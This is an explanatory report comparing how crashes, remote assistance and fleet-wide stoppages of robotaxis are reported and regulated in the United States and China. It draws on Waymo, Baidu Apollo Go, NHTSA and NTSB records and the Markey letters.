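The order also depends on companies learning of crashes involving their vehicles. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a stationary Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on some roads. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports. It learned of another fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards, when federal investigators contacted it.

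One of Ford's data-collection programmes took its last sample from the San Antonio car six seconds before the impact. But the NTSB found that Ford had not designed its programmes to report airbag deployments, so nothing alerted the company to the crash. The car's BlueCruise recorder saved no data about the crash either. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some Level 2 crashes, and asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically.

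This weakness matters much less for robotaxis. A robotaxi operator runs its own cars and stays in contact with them, so it should learn of crashes directly. The file still depends on each company's honesty. NHTSA compares the reports with police records and news coverage, but it rejected calls for independent checks because they would cause delay. A company can leave out the most important facts, as Cruise did in 2023 when it withheld footage of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian. The file also does not show how often remote staff help a car out of trouble, which American operators have refused to disclose.

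### What Chinese officials receive

China's 2021 national rules for road trials set a shorter deadline than NHTSA's for the worst crashes. If someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or a vehicle is wrecked, the company must tell the city or provincial authorities within 24 hours. Once the police have decided who was responsible, the company has five working days to submit a written report on the cause. Local officials then pass the information to the national ministries that oversee the trials.

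The cars must also be able to transmit their position, speed and driving mode in real time, and to store data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or system failure. Shenzhen's local law has a similar 90-second rule and also requires video from inside and outside the car.

On paper, a Chinese city official should learn of a fatal robotaxi crash sooner than NHTSA would, and should later receive an analysis of its cause. Companies describe what happened on NHTSA's form, and the agency has to follow up if it wants more. However, the American order covers many more minor crashes, and companies report directly to a national agency that can compare them across cities.

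Outsiders cannot tell how well the Chinese rules work in practice. They don't know how many reports companies file, how many arrive late, or whether a city that has invested in an operator reads that operator's reports critically.

### What the Chinese public receives

The 2021 rules do not require officials to publish any of these reports, and no national file lists robotaxi crashes by company. The police tell the people involved how they assigned responsibility. Everyone else usually learns of a crash from a bystander's video, perhaps followed by a short statement from the police or the operator.

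Some Chinese authorities have volunteered more information. Beijing began publishing annual reports on its road tests in 2019, and the first listed the distance each company had driven, including about 140,000 km for Baidu. NHTSA has never required American companies to report that figure. But outsiders need both distances and crash counts to calculate a crash rate.

Baidu has released a few safety figures. In 2024, it said that Apollo Go's cars led to one-fourteenth as many insurance claims as human drivers. In November 2025, it said that an airbag deployed only once every 10.14 million km. Both figures are favourable and may well be true, but Baidu released no list of crashes with either, so nobody outside the company can recalculate them or check which kilometres it counted.

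Securities law also requires Pony.ai and WeRide to tell investors in New York and Hong Kong about matters that could affect the value of their shares, such as the loss of an important permit. A crash in Guangzhou that broke someone's leg would seldom have to be disclosed under that rule.

Pony.ai's record in California shows how much local rules affect what outsiders learn about a crash. In October 2021, one of the Chinese company's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, injuring no one. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit, and Pony.ai later recalled three vehicles to correct the software fault that caused the crash. These details are public even though the crash was minor. Outsiders rarely learn as much about a crash in China, even when the same company is involved.

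Chinese authorities also restrict news about accidents. After a collision between two high-speed trains killed 40 people near Wenzhou in 2011, propaganda officials told news organisations not to question the official account or elaborate on it, according to instructions published by the website China Digital Times. Pressure on critics of carmakers is more recent. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced in 2025 that it was suing 37 online commentators for defamation. Later that year, six government departments ran a three-month campaign against online misconduct in the car industry. Its targets included exaggerated advertising by carmakers and "malicious" attacks on them, a label that could also deter truthful witnesses from speaking.

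The restrictions are far from total. When three people died in a Xiaomi car in March 2025, the crash became national news within days. The restrictions also don't show that anyone has hidden a fatal robotaxi crash, but they make a lack of bad news from Wuhan weaker evidence of safety than a lack of bad news from Phoenix would be.

| | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
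| Serious robotaxi crash, United States | Report to NHTSA within five days | Most of that report, in a monthly file; the company may withhold the written account |
| Serious robotaxi crash, China | Report to local authorities within 24 hours, then a written analysis of the cause | Whatever officials, the company or bystanders release |
| Distance driven, United States | On request during an NHTSA investigation; regular ride data in California | Waymo's voluntary figures and California's ride data |
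| Distance driven, China | Real-time position and speed from cars in trials | Totals that companies choose to announce |

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo has published much more evidence on this question than any other operator. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's September 2026 update covers 271 million driverless miles (about 437 million km). Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, Waymo calculates a 95% reduction, with about 3 crashes compared with the 58 it expected for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

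The comparison with human drivers depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. In the edition that runs to March 2026, Waymo starts with the crashes that police recorded in the areas where it operates and the distance that people drove there, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Finally, it raises the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of them.

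The result is 3.91 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.71 for Waymo, which is 82% lower. The easiest step to dispute is the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human figure would be about 2.66 (3.91 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

The choice of city has a larger effect. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.70) and Los Angeles (0.91), but the company's estimate for human drivers is three times as high in San Francisco (7.25 against 2.42). Its cars appear 90% safer than human drivers in San Francisco and 62% safer in Los Angeles, mainly because the estimates for human drivers differ.

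IIHS did its own analysis of the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

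The two analyses differ more on individual cities. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a relatively small sample, whereas Waymo reports 79% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's main figure includes crashes that damaged only property, so the two analyses measured different things. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco result. If human drivers there seldom report minor crashes, they will look safer than they are. Either way, percentages for a single city are best treated as rough estimates.

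The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limits that IIHS's researchers acknowledged. During the study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people who could be injured in a crash. This second limit could be substantial because many of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, but it cannot explain why Waymo's cars were in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

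Streetsblog USA raised a different objection, that the human average sets a "way too low" standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo agrees that sober, attentive drivers would be a useful comparison, but it cannot find out how many miles they drive. It has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare its injury and damage claims with those of people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment than the average vehicle.

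Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash reports, so its work independently checks the method more than the data. But Waymo would struggle to hide many serious crashes, because police, hospitals and lawyers would know about them. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on city streets.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's entire distance. Waymo's cars have also been involved in fatal crashes they did not cause, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles. With numbers this small, one or two such crashes could change the comparison completely.

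### Can anyone rank Waymo against Apollo Go?

Airbag deployments look like the best common measure, because Baidu and Waymo have both published a rate and whether an airbag deployed is rarely in dispute. Baidu reports one deployment per 10.14 million km for Apollo Go, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's March 2026 edition gives two rates per million miles: 0.06 for airbags in its own cars and 0.30 for airbags in any vehicle involved in the crash. Baidu's headline figure does not specify which vehicles it covers. Apollo Go's rate is more than twice Waymo's if the figure covers only Baidu's own cars, but about half Waymo's if it covers every vehicle in the crash.

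At the rate Baidu claims, 240 million km of driving would produce about 24 airbag deployments. That would be enough for a rough comparison if Baidu published the definition it uses, the cities and the share of the distance driven with nobody at the wheel, all of which it presumably has.

Deaths are harder to compare, even with full disclosure. After *N* miles without a death, an operator can say with 95% confidence only that its fleet's rate is below about 3/*N* deaths per mile. This is why a fleet would need 250 million miles without a death to show that it matches American drivers.

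If 240 million of Apollo Go's kilometres (about 149 million miles) were driverless and nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3 divided by 149 million, or about 2.0 deaths per 100 million miles. That is well above the average of 1.2 for American drivers. A fleet as deadly as American drivers would have about a 17% chance of covering the distance without a death. Even if all 390 million of Apollo Go's recorded kilometres had been driverless, the limit would fall only to about 1.2. Apollo Go's true rate could be far lower than either limit, but a record without deaths over these distances would not be enough to show that.

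The averages for human drivers are not comparable either. China's police traditionally count a road death only if the person dies within seven days of the crash, while American figures allow 30. The gap between official and outside estimates is much larger. The World Health Organization's 2018 road safety report estimated about 256,000 road deaths in China in 2016, more than four times the official count of about 58,000. A claim that a robotaxi is safer than a Chinese driver therefore means something very different depending on which total it is based on.

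A higher human death rate would also make it easier for a robotaxi to look good. Suppose human drivers in one city cause 4 deaths per 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet there causes 0.8, or 80% fewer. In another city, human drivers cause 1.2 and a different fleet causes 0.48, or 60% fewer. The first fleet improves more on human drivers but kills more people per mile. It might still be the better driver if its streets are full of scooters and the other fleet's are wide and quiet.

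## How do people help driverless cars from a distance?

When a driverless car meets something its software cannot resolve, a worker in an office, sometimes on another continent, can help. Crash counts and mileage do not include these workers. In remote assistance, the worker gives the car information or advice and the car still does the driving, while in remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates the car.

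### How a request for advice works

Seven American companies described their systems in letters to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote worker to a dispatcher who advises a human driver. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave the clearest account of a single request in its own letter, which Markey published in the same file. Suppose one of its cars reaches a hotel entrance and finds cones across the lane it planned to use:

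1. The car comes to a safe stop and sends a request, with details of the scene and a proposed plan.
2. A worker in Las Vegas looks at the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but cannot see or hear the passengers.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blocked area.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and follows the suggestion only if it can do so safely.

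Waymo's cars also send requests when they could continue without help. A worker may only need to check whether the car is clean or occupied, or may need to provide a path around an obstacle. The next free worker with the right training answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. According to Waymo's letter, the driving system keeps working on the problem and resolves the vast majority of requests before the worker replies.

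If the connection fails, the car should reach a minimal risk condition without help. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop, and the company sends staff in person if nobody can solve the problem remotely. This works well on a quiet street with space at the kerb, but less well when a car has asked for help because it couldn't find a way out of a blocked junction, or when a whole fleet loses contact at once.

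### When the worker drives the car

Baidu's Apollo Go has used remote driving. *Comparing Robotaxis*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, describes his rides with Apollo Go in Wuhan and Waymo in San Francisco in early 2025. When an Apollo Go car needed help, he wrote, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steered, braked and accelerated it with controls like those in a car. The remote driver controls the car continuously, whereas a Motional worker approves or suggests a plan.

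Smith could not tell for certain when a person was driving, but he suspected it when the car became more assertive and its steering wheel turned more gradually. On one congested freeway, his robotaxi got stuck between two streams of merging vehicles, and he thought a remote driver got it out.

He also did not know what the car would do if the remote driver failed to respond. A car that could reach a minimal risk condition alone would be a true Level 4 system, but he argued that Level 3 might be a better description if the car would be left in a dangerous position while it waited. He had a similar doubt about Waymo, whose cars might pause in a traffic lane while they waited for advice. He could not answer either question from a few rides, and Baidu may have changed its system since then.

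Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its remote staff first try smaller steps, such as restarting a system, changing the route or nudging the car a short distance. If those fail, a worker can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary first. Tesla argues that remote driving gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for its own staff or an emergency crew to arrive.

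Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, unlike some American and Chinese competitors, because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. But it has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. The car moves forward at 2 mph with its steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

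### How much does a delay matter?

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres every second. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver, the car is about 3.5 metres ahead of where the screen shows it.

Suppose a child runs into the road. The picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the worker takes one second to react, and the command to brake takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. The car travels about 21 metres before it starts to brake. A person in the driver's seat with the same reaction time would start braking after 14 metres, so the connection adds 7 metres. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the same connection would add just over 2 metres.

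Such delays matter less in remote assistance because the car should brake for the child without consulting anyone. A worker takes seconds to answer anyway, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car. The larger danger is that the worker gives the wrong answer.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He asked each company 14 questions, including how often remote staff intervened, where they worked, what qualifications they held and how long signals took to reach them. His staff then asked follow-up questions, and his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

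None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene. Tesla did not address the question in its letter. Waymo said the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its driving system. May Mobility said the numbers could be misleading because companies measure help differently. That is a fair point, since checking for litter is not the same as finding a path through a crash scene, but a common definition would solve the problem.

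Motional came closest to disclosing how often its cars need remote help. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars had become better at getting around such obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they still needed help.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote help had contributed to. Motional reported none. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports. It leaves the written accounts in those reports public, but the federal scheme does not cover near misses. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

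Waymo also withheld the number of cars per worker, but other figures in its letter allow a rough estimate. It had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker if the whole fleet was running. The cars covered more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles (550 km) for every hour that a worker was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the workers could handle one every three miles. But they might get only one every 300 miles and spend most of their shift waiting, so staffing figures alone can't show how independent the cars are.

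The delay figures were more informative, although Aurora and Tesla gave none. The distances below show how far a car travels at 50 km/h during the typical delay.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 1.4–1.9 m | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | 2.1 m | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 2.8 m | Not given |
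| Waymo, Philippine staff | 250 milliseconds | 3.5 m | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back | 4.2 m and 1.1 m | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | Not given | 333 milliseconds |

Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance in research or federal standards, so each company sets its own. It also called the variation in companies' reported delays a serious risk, which seems too strong where staff only give advice. Tesla's lack of a reported figure is more worrying because its workers can drive its cars remotely.

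Of the seven, only Waymo used staff overseas, which it revealed at a Senate hearing in February. About half of its remote workers were in the Philippines and held Philippine driving licences. Waymo said that it trains them in local American road rules, and that only staff in the United States handle crashes and other complex events. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine staff.

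Licensing is a more serious concern than distance, because staff may have to answer questions that depend on American traffic law. But the wrong answer investigators have described in most detail came from staff in Michigan.

### The school bus in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children with its red lights flashing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car failed to stay stopped for one on 12 January 2026.

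At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

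The car operated correctly until a remote worker gave it the wrong advice. All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cited the case as a reason to doubt this. His office asked whether the worker had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture the worker saw. Neither explanation seems likely, because the worker was in the United States and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed. The NTSB has not said why the worker made the mistake.

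The mistake exposes a limit in the safeguard the companies described. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but a wrong answer about whether a bus's signals are active is much harder to reject, because the car's system requested help when it was unsure about those signals. The road ahead may have been clear, but the car still had to stay stopped in case a child ran out.

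The case also bears on Waymo's openness, because the public learned of the worker's mistake from the NTSB's account, published on 3 March, and not from the company. On 17 February, five weeks after the incident, Waymo had declined to tell Markey about any crashes or near misses involving remote advice. It may not have regarded the Austin case as a near miss, and NTSB rules restrict what companies involved in an investigation can release.

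### The recall over school buses

By January, Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were passing school buses, but that fault had a different cause. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces it to a software release in August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

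Waymo's first known case was on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The filing explains the cause clearly enough for a rival to check its own software, which is a good sign on the measure of publishing causes. But according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened its investigation on 17 October after learning of the problem from a media report about a case in Atlanta, not from Waymo. Waymo did not have to report the case under the federal reporting order, which does not cover passing a bus without a crash.

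Austin's school district eventually counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had. The incident on East Oltorf Street shows that Waymo cars were still on the road at those times in January. By then, Waymo had identified a cause and made a repair, but the problem continued, which makes its decision to keep running harder to defend.

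Two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, the district reported that a Waymo car had passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

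Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That may mean later changes worked, but citations are an incomplete measure because a camera or police officer has to catch the car.

NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from remote workers caused many of them, Waymo would have to change its training or the questions its cars send, as well as its driving software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

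### What Chinese rules require

China has a written staffing ratio for remote safety officers, which the United States lacks at federal level. Under the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (December 2023), a fully autonomous taxi may use a remote safety officer instead of one on board, in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The ratio of remote officers to vehicles must be "no less than 1:3", which means at least one officer for every three cars. MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023) gives the same interpretation.

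Safety officers must also be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency. An officer working from an office seems to need a way to drive the car remotely, or at least to stop it. The rule could help explain why Baidu built a system with a remote steering wheel, although Tesla chose remote driving without such a rule.

The ratio may not apply to today's robotaxis. On China's national scale, "fully autonomous" means Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4, which the scale calls "highly autonomous", and the guidelines require highly autonomous taxis to carry a safety officer. Yet Chinese cities have let Level 4 robotaxis run with no safety officer on board.

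The guidelines cover vehicles that MIIT has admitted to the market, so they may not apply to robotaxis, which have mostly run under city pilots. Georgetown University's translators had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025, nearly two years after the trial version appeared.

The guidelines let local transport departments set stricter requirements than the ministry's, so cities have most of the practical power over remote staffing. Hong Kong makes its own traffic rules. In February 2026, it let staff in a control centre monitor Apollo Go's test cars while a backup operator stayed in each vehicle. Global Times' *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026) reports that the Transport Department judged these trials safe, stable, accurate and smooth. The department then allowed tests with nobody at the wheel from 27 July.

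American rules on remote staff are patchy. California sets training requirements, and Nuro told Markey that the state's DMV reviews the company's remote workers there and adds them to its permits. Zoox said its 2025 federal exemption for demonstrations allowed remote guidance and required training and reporting. None of the seven companies mentioned a limit on cars per worker.

### What is known about practice in China

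Chinese officials should know a good deal about remote staffing, because the guidelines require operators to give local transport, police and emergency departments a safety plan that includes their staffing. Their cars must also store any remote commands received just before a crash. An investigator could use those records to check whether a person or the software was driving, which Smith could only guess from the back seat.

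Little of this information has to be public. Under the guidelines, officials should inspect operators at random and publish the results, but operators don't have to publish their staffing levels or how often their workers take over. In the United States, Markey got companies to disclose where their staff worked and, in most cases, how long signals took to reach them. He also put the companies' refusals on record.

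Pony.ai discusses remote staffing with investors because it affects profits. Its finance chief, Wang Haojun, said the remote assistance ratio and fleet size are the main things to watch in a Level 4 business, according to the investment platform LongPort. AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, a company announcement, says the company's new light trucks will be able to share the robotaxis' remote assistance service. Sharing staff saves money, but it also means outsiders can't tell from a single staffing total how many people support the taxis. WeRide's published figures on fleet size and daily rides per car don't show how many people support its taxis either.

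In 2025, Pony.ai told investors that it expected to have one remote worker for every 30 cars by the end of that year. At that ratio, the 2,768 robotaxis it had in September 2026 would need about 92 workers on duty if all were running, compared with 923 under the ministry's ratio. Cities may have approved much lighter staffing than the guidelines suggest, or Pony.ai may count its remote assistants separately from its safety officers. Pony.ai's target is also fairly close to the estimate of 43 cars per worker for Waymo, so the two companies may staff their fleets similarly despite very different written rules.

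## What happened when whole fleets stopped in Wuhan and San Francisco?

Operators that use staffing ratios like these assume that only a few cars will need help at once. That assumption failed in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, when dozens of robotaxis in each city stopped in traffic in a single evening. Both operators were slow to answer the people trying to reach them. The two events allow the closest available comparison between the countries, because Waymo and Baidu each had to explain a failure that bystanders had already filmed.

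### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and several other vehicles hit them from behind. In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin Global put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, but that count dated from late 2024.

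Some passengers got help much faster than others. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. Another passenger had to call more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 刘. A third pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds and got out.

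Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, helping passengers out and towing the vehicles. TechNode reports that they had evacuated everyone by the early hours of 1 April. By then the traffic police had also published a notice saying that nobody was hurt, that the likely cause was a system failure, and that the investigation was continuing.

The police quickly confirmed the event, but their explanation, "system failure", gave other operators nothing specific to check in their own cars. Baidu had issued no public statement when Wang's article appeared.

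### What probably went wrong

The evidence suggests that the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers. The automated message and the employee who answered the emergency button both mentioned the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communications breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. By July, Liu presented the lost connection as the established cause but named no source.

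If that is right, the cars may have behaved as Baidu designed them to. They appear to have reached a minimal risk condition by stopping where they were. An industry insider quoted by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, defended this as a deliberate safety strategy, but Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside. The stoppage supports Smith's doubt that Apollo Go's cars were truly Level 4, although only a published cause could settle whether they were.

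There had also been a warning. Several Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's streets and held up traffic in July 2024, according to 刘.

### From a city's suspension to a national freeze

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had stopped taking orders anywhere in Wuhan. Accounts of the next few weeks conflict. Customer service also told Wang that operations had resumed, but *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reported in late June that residents had last seen the cars on the road nearly two months before. Some cars may therefore have run in April.

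On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the root cause. The official promised that they would publish the findings and the repairs.

National officials then widened the response to the whole industry. At a meeting in April, they told local authorities to carry out self-inspections and supervise road tests more strictly. On 29 April, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or enter more cities, according to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (Parashuraman, 2026). Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report, and neither Baidu nor the three ministries Reuters contacted replied.

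Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally, which is consistent with a freeze on new permits only. Their shares still fell, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) later lent some support to Bloomberg's report, citing Caixin's reporting that regulators ordered checks across the industry and that several companies expanded more slowly.

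The freeze is good evidence that Chinese officials will put safety ahead of growth in an industry they are trying to promote, at least for a few months. It also makes sense as a precaution if rivals' cars might share Baidu's weakness. But unless officials briefed the companies privately, Pony.ai's engineers had no way to know which weakness to look for.

China's mandatory safety standard partly addressed such stoppages. By 16 June, its drafters had finished a version for approval that required a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance using its own on-board system. MIIT had already published a draft for comment in February, so the Wuhan stoppage did not prompt the standard, though it may have made this requirement harder to oppose.

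### The return to Wuhan

In early July, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits were available again by 23 July. In early August, residents could hail Apollo Go cars in Hanyang, Caidian and the city's economic development zone, though some in Caidian waited a long time and no car accepted the trip. The government sent its draft traffic law to the legislature later that month.

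On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app. The notice describes the technology as still being tested and verified, and lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. Apollo Go treats anyone who orders a ride as having accepted these risks. Baidu describes the technology more candidly here than it usually does, but in a notice that shifts risk to the passenger.

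By 5 September, more than five months after the stoppage, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and the findings that the transport bureau promised had not appeared. Apollo Go had not replied to questions a news outlet sent on 26 August.

The status of the Wuhan service was still unclear in November. Local officials told residents that Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a staged return of commercial service, which suggests that the August rides were more limited than they first looked. 虎嗅网 reported that Baidu's third-quarter results left Wuhan out of their account of robotaxi progress and instead highlighted 170% growth in driverless orders in Shenzhen. Wuhan had been Baidu's showpiece, and in August 2025 the company's founder, Robin Li, had said that the cars there earned enough to cover their direct running costs.

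On 17 November, the day after those results, Li said at APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The Wuhan stoppage doesn't contradict his claim, because a hundred stopped cars can block a city's ring roads without adding an injury to the company's statistics. We can therefore learn little about this kind of failure from a crash rate.

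### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the reply.

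That check works well when only a few signals fail. But suppose many fail, and cars send 25 requests a minute to remote workers who can answer only 20. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. The stopped cars also hold up other traffic, including other robotaxis.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and Waymo's cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose sharply and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

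Meanwhile, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. he told her that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle report based on the messages, suggests that nobody promptly told him about the suspension. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that the locations he had sent were clear and apologised for the "disconnect".

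Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), on 23 December, three days after the power cut. It said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in their requests for confirmation had created a backlog and added to congestion. The company had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. It was now sending every car an update with information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively.

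William Riggs, an engineering professor, defended Waymo, arguing that the cars could have kept traffic moving if they had not needed human confirmation. He may be right about the congestion, but the update also removes that human check at junctions where a mistake could cause a crash. Waymo has published no test results showing how the cars perform without it.

### How the numbers came out

Waymo was less open about the scale of the failure. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, its representative acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed its data on stopped cars was confidential. Three weeks later, after the commission sent written questions, Waymo released the main figures and called the disclosure voluntary.

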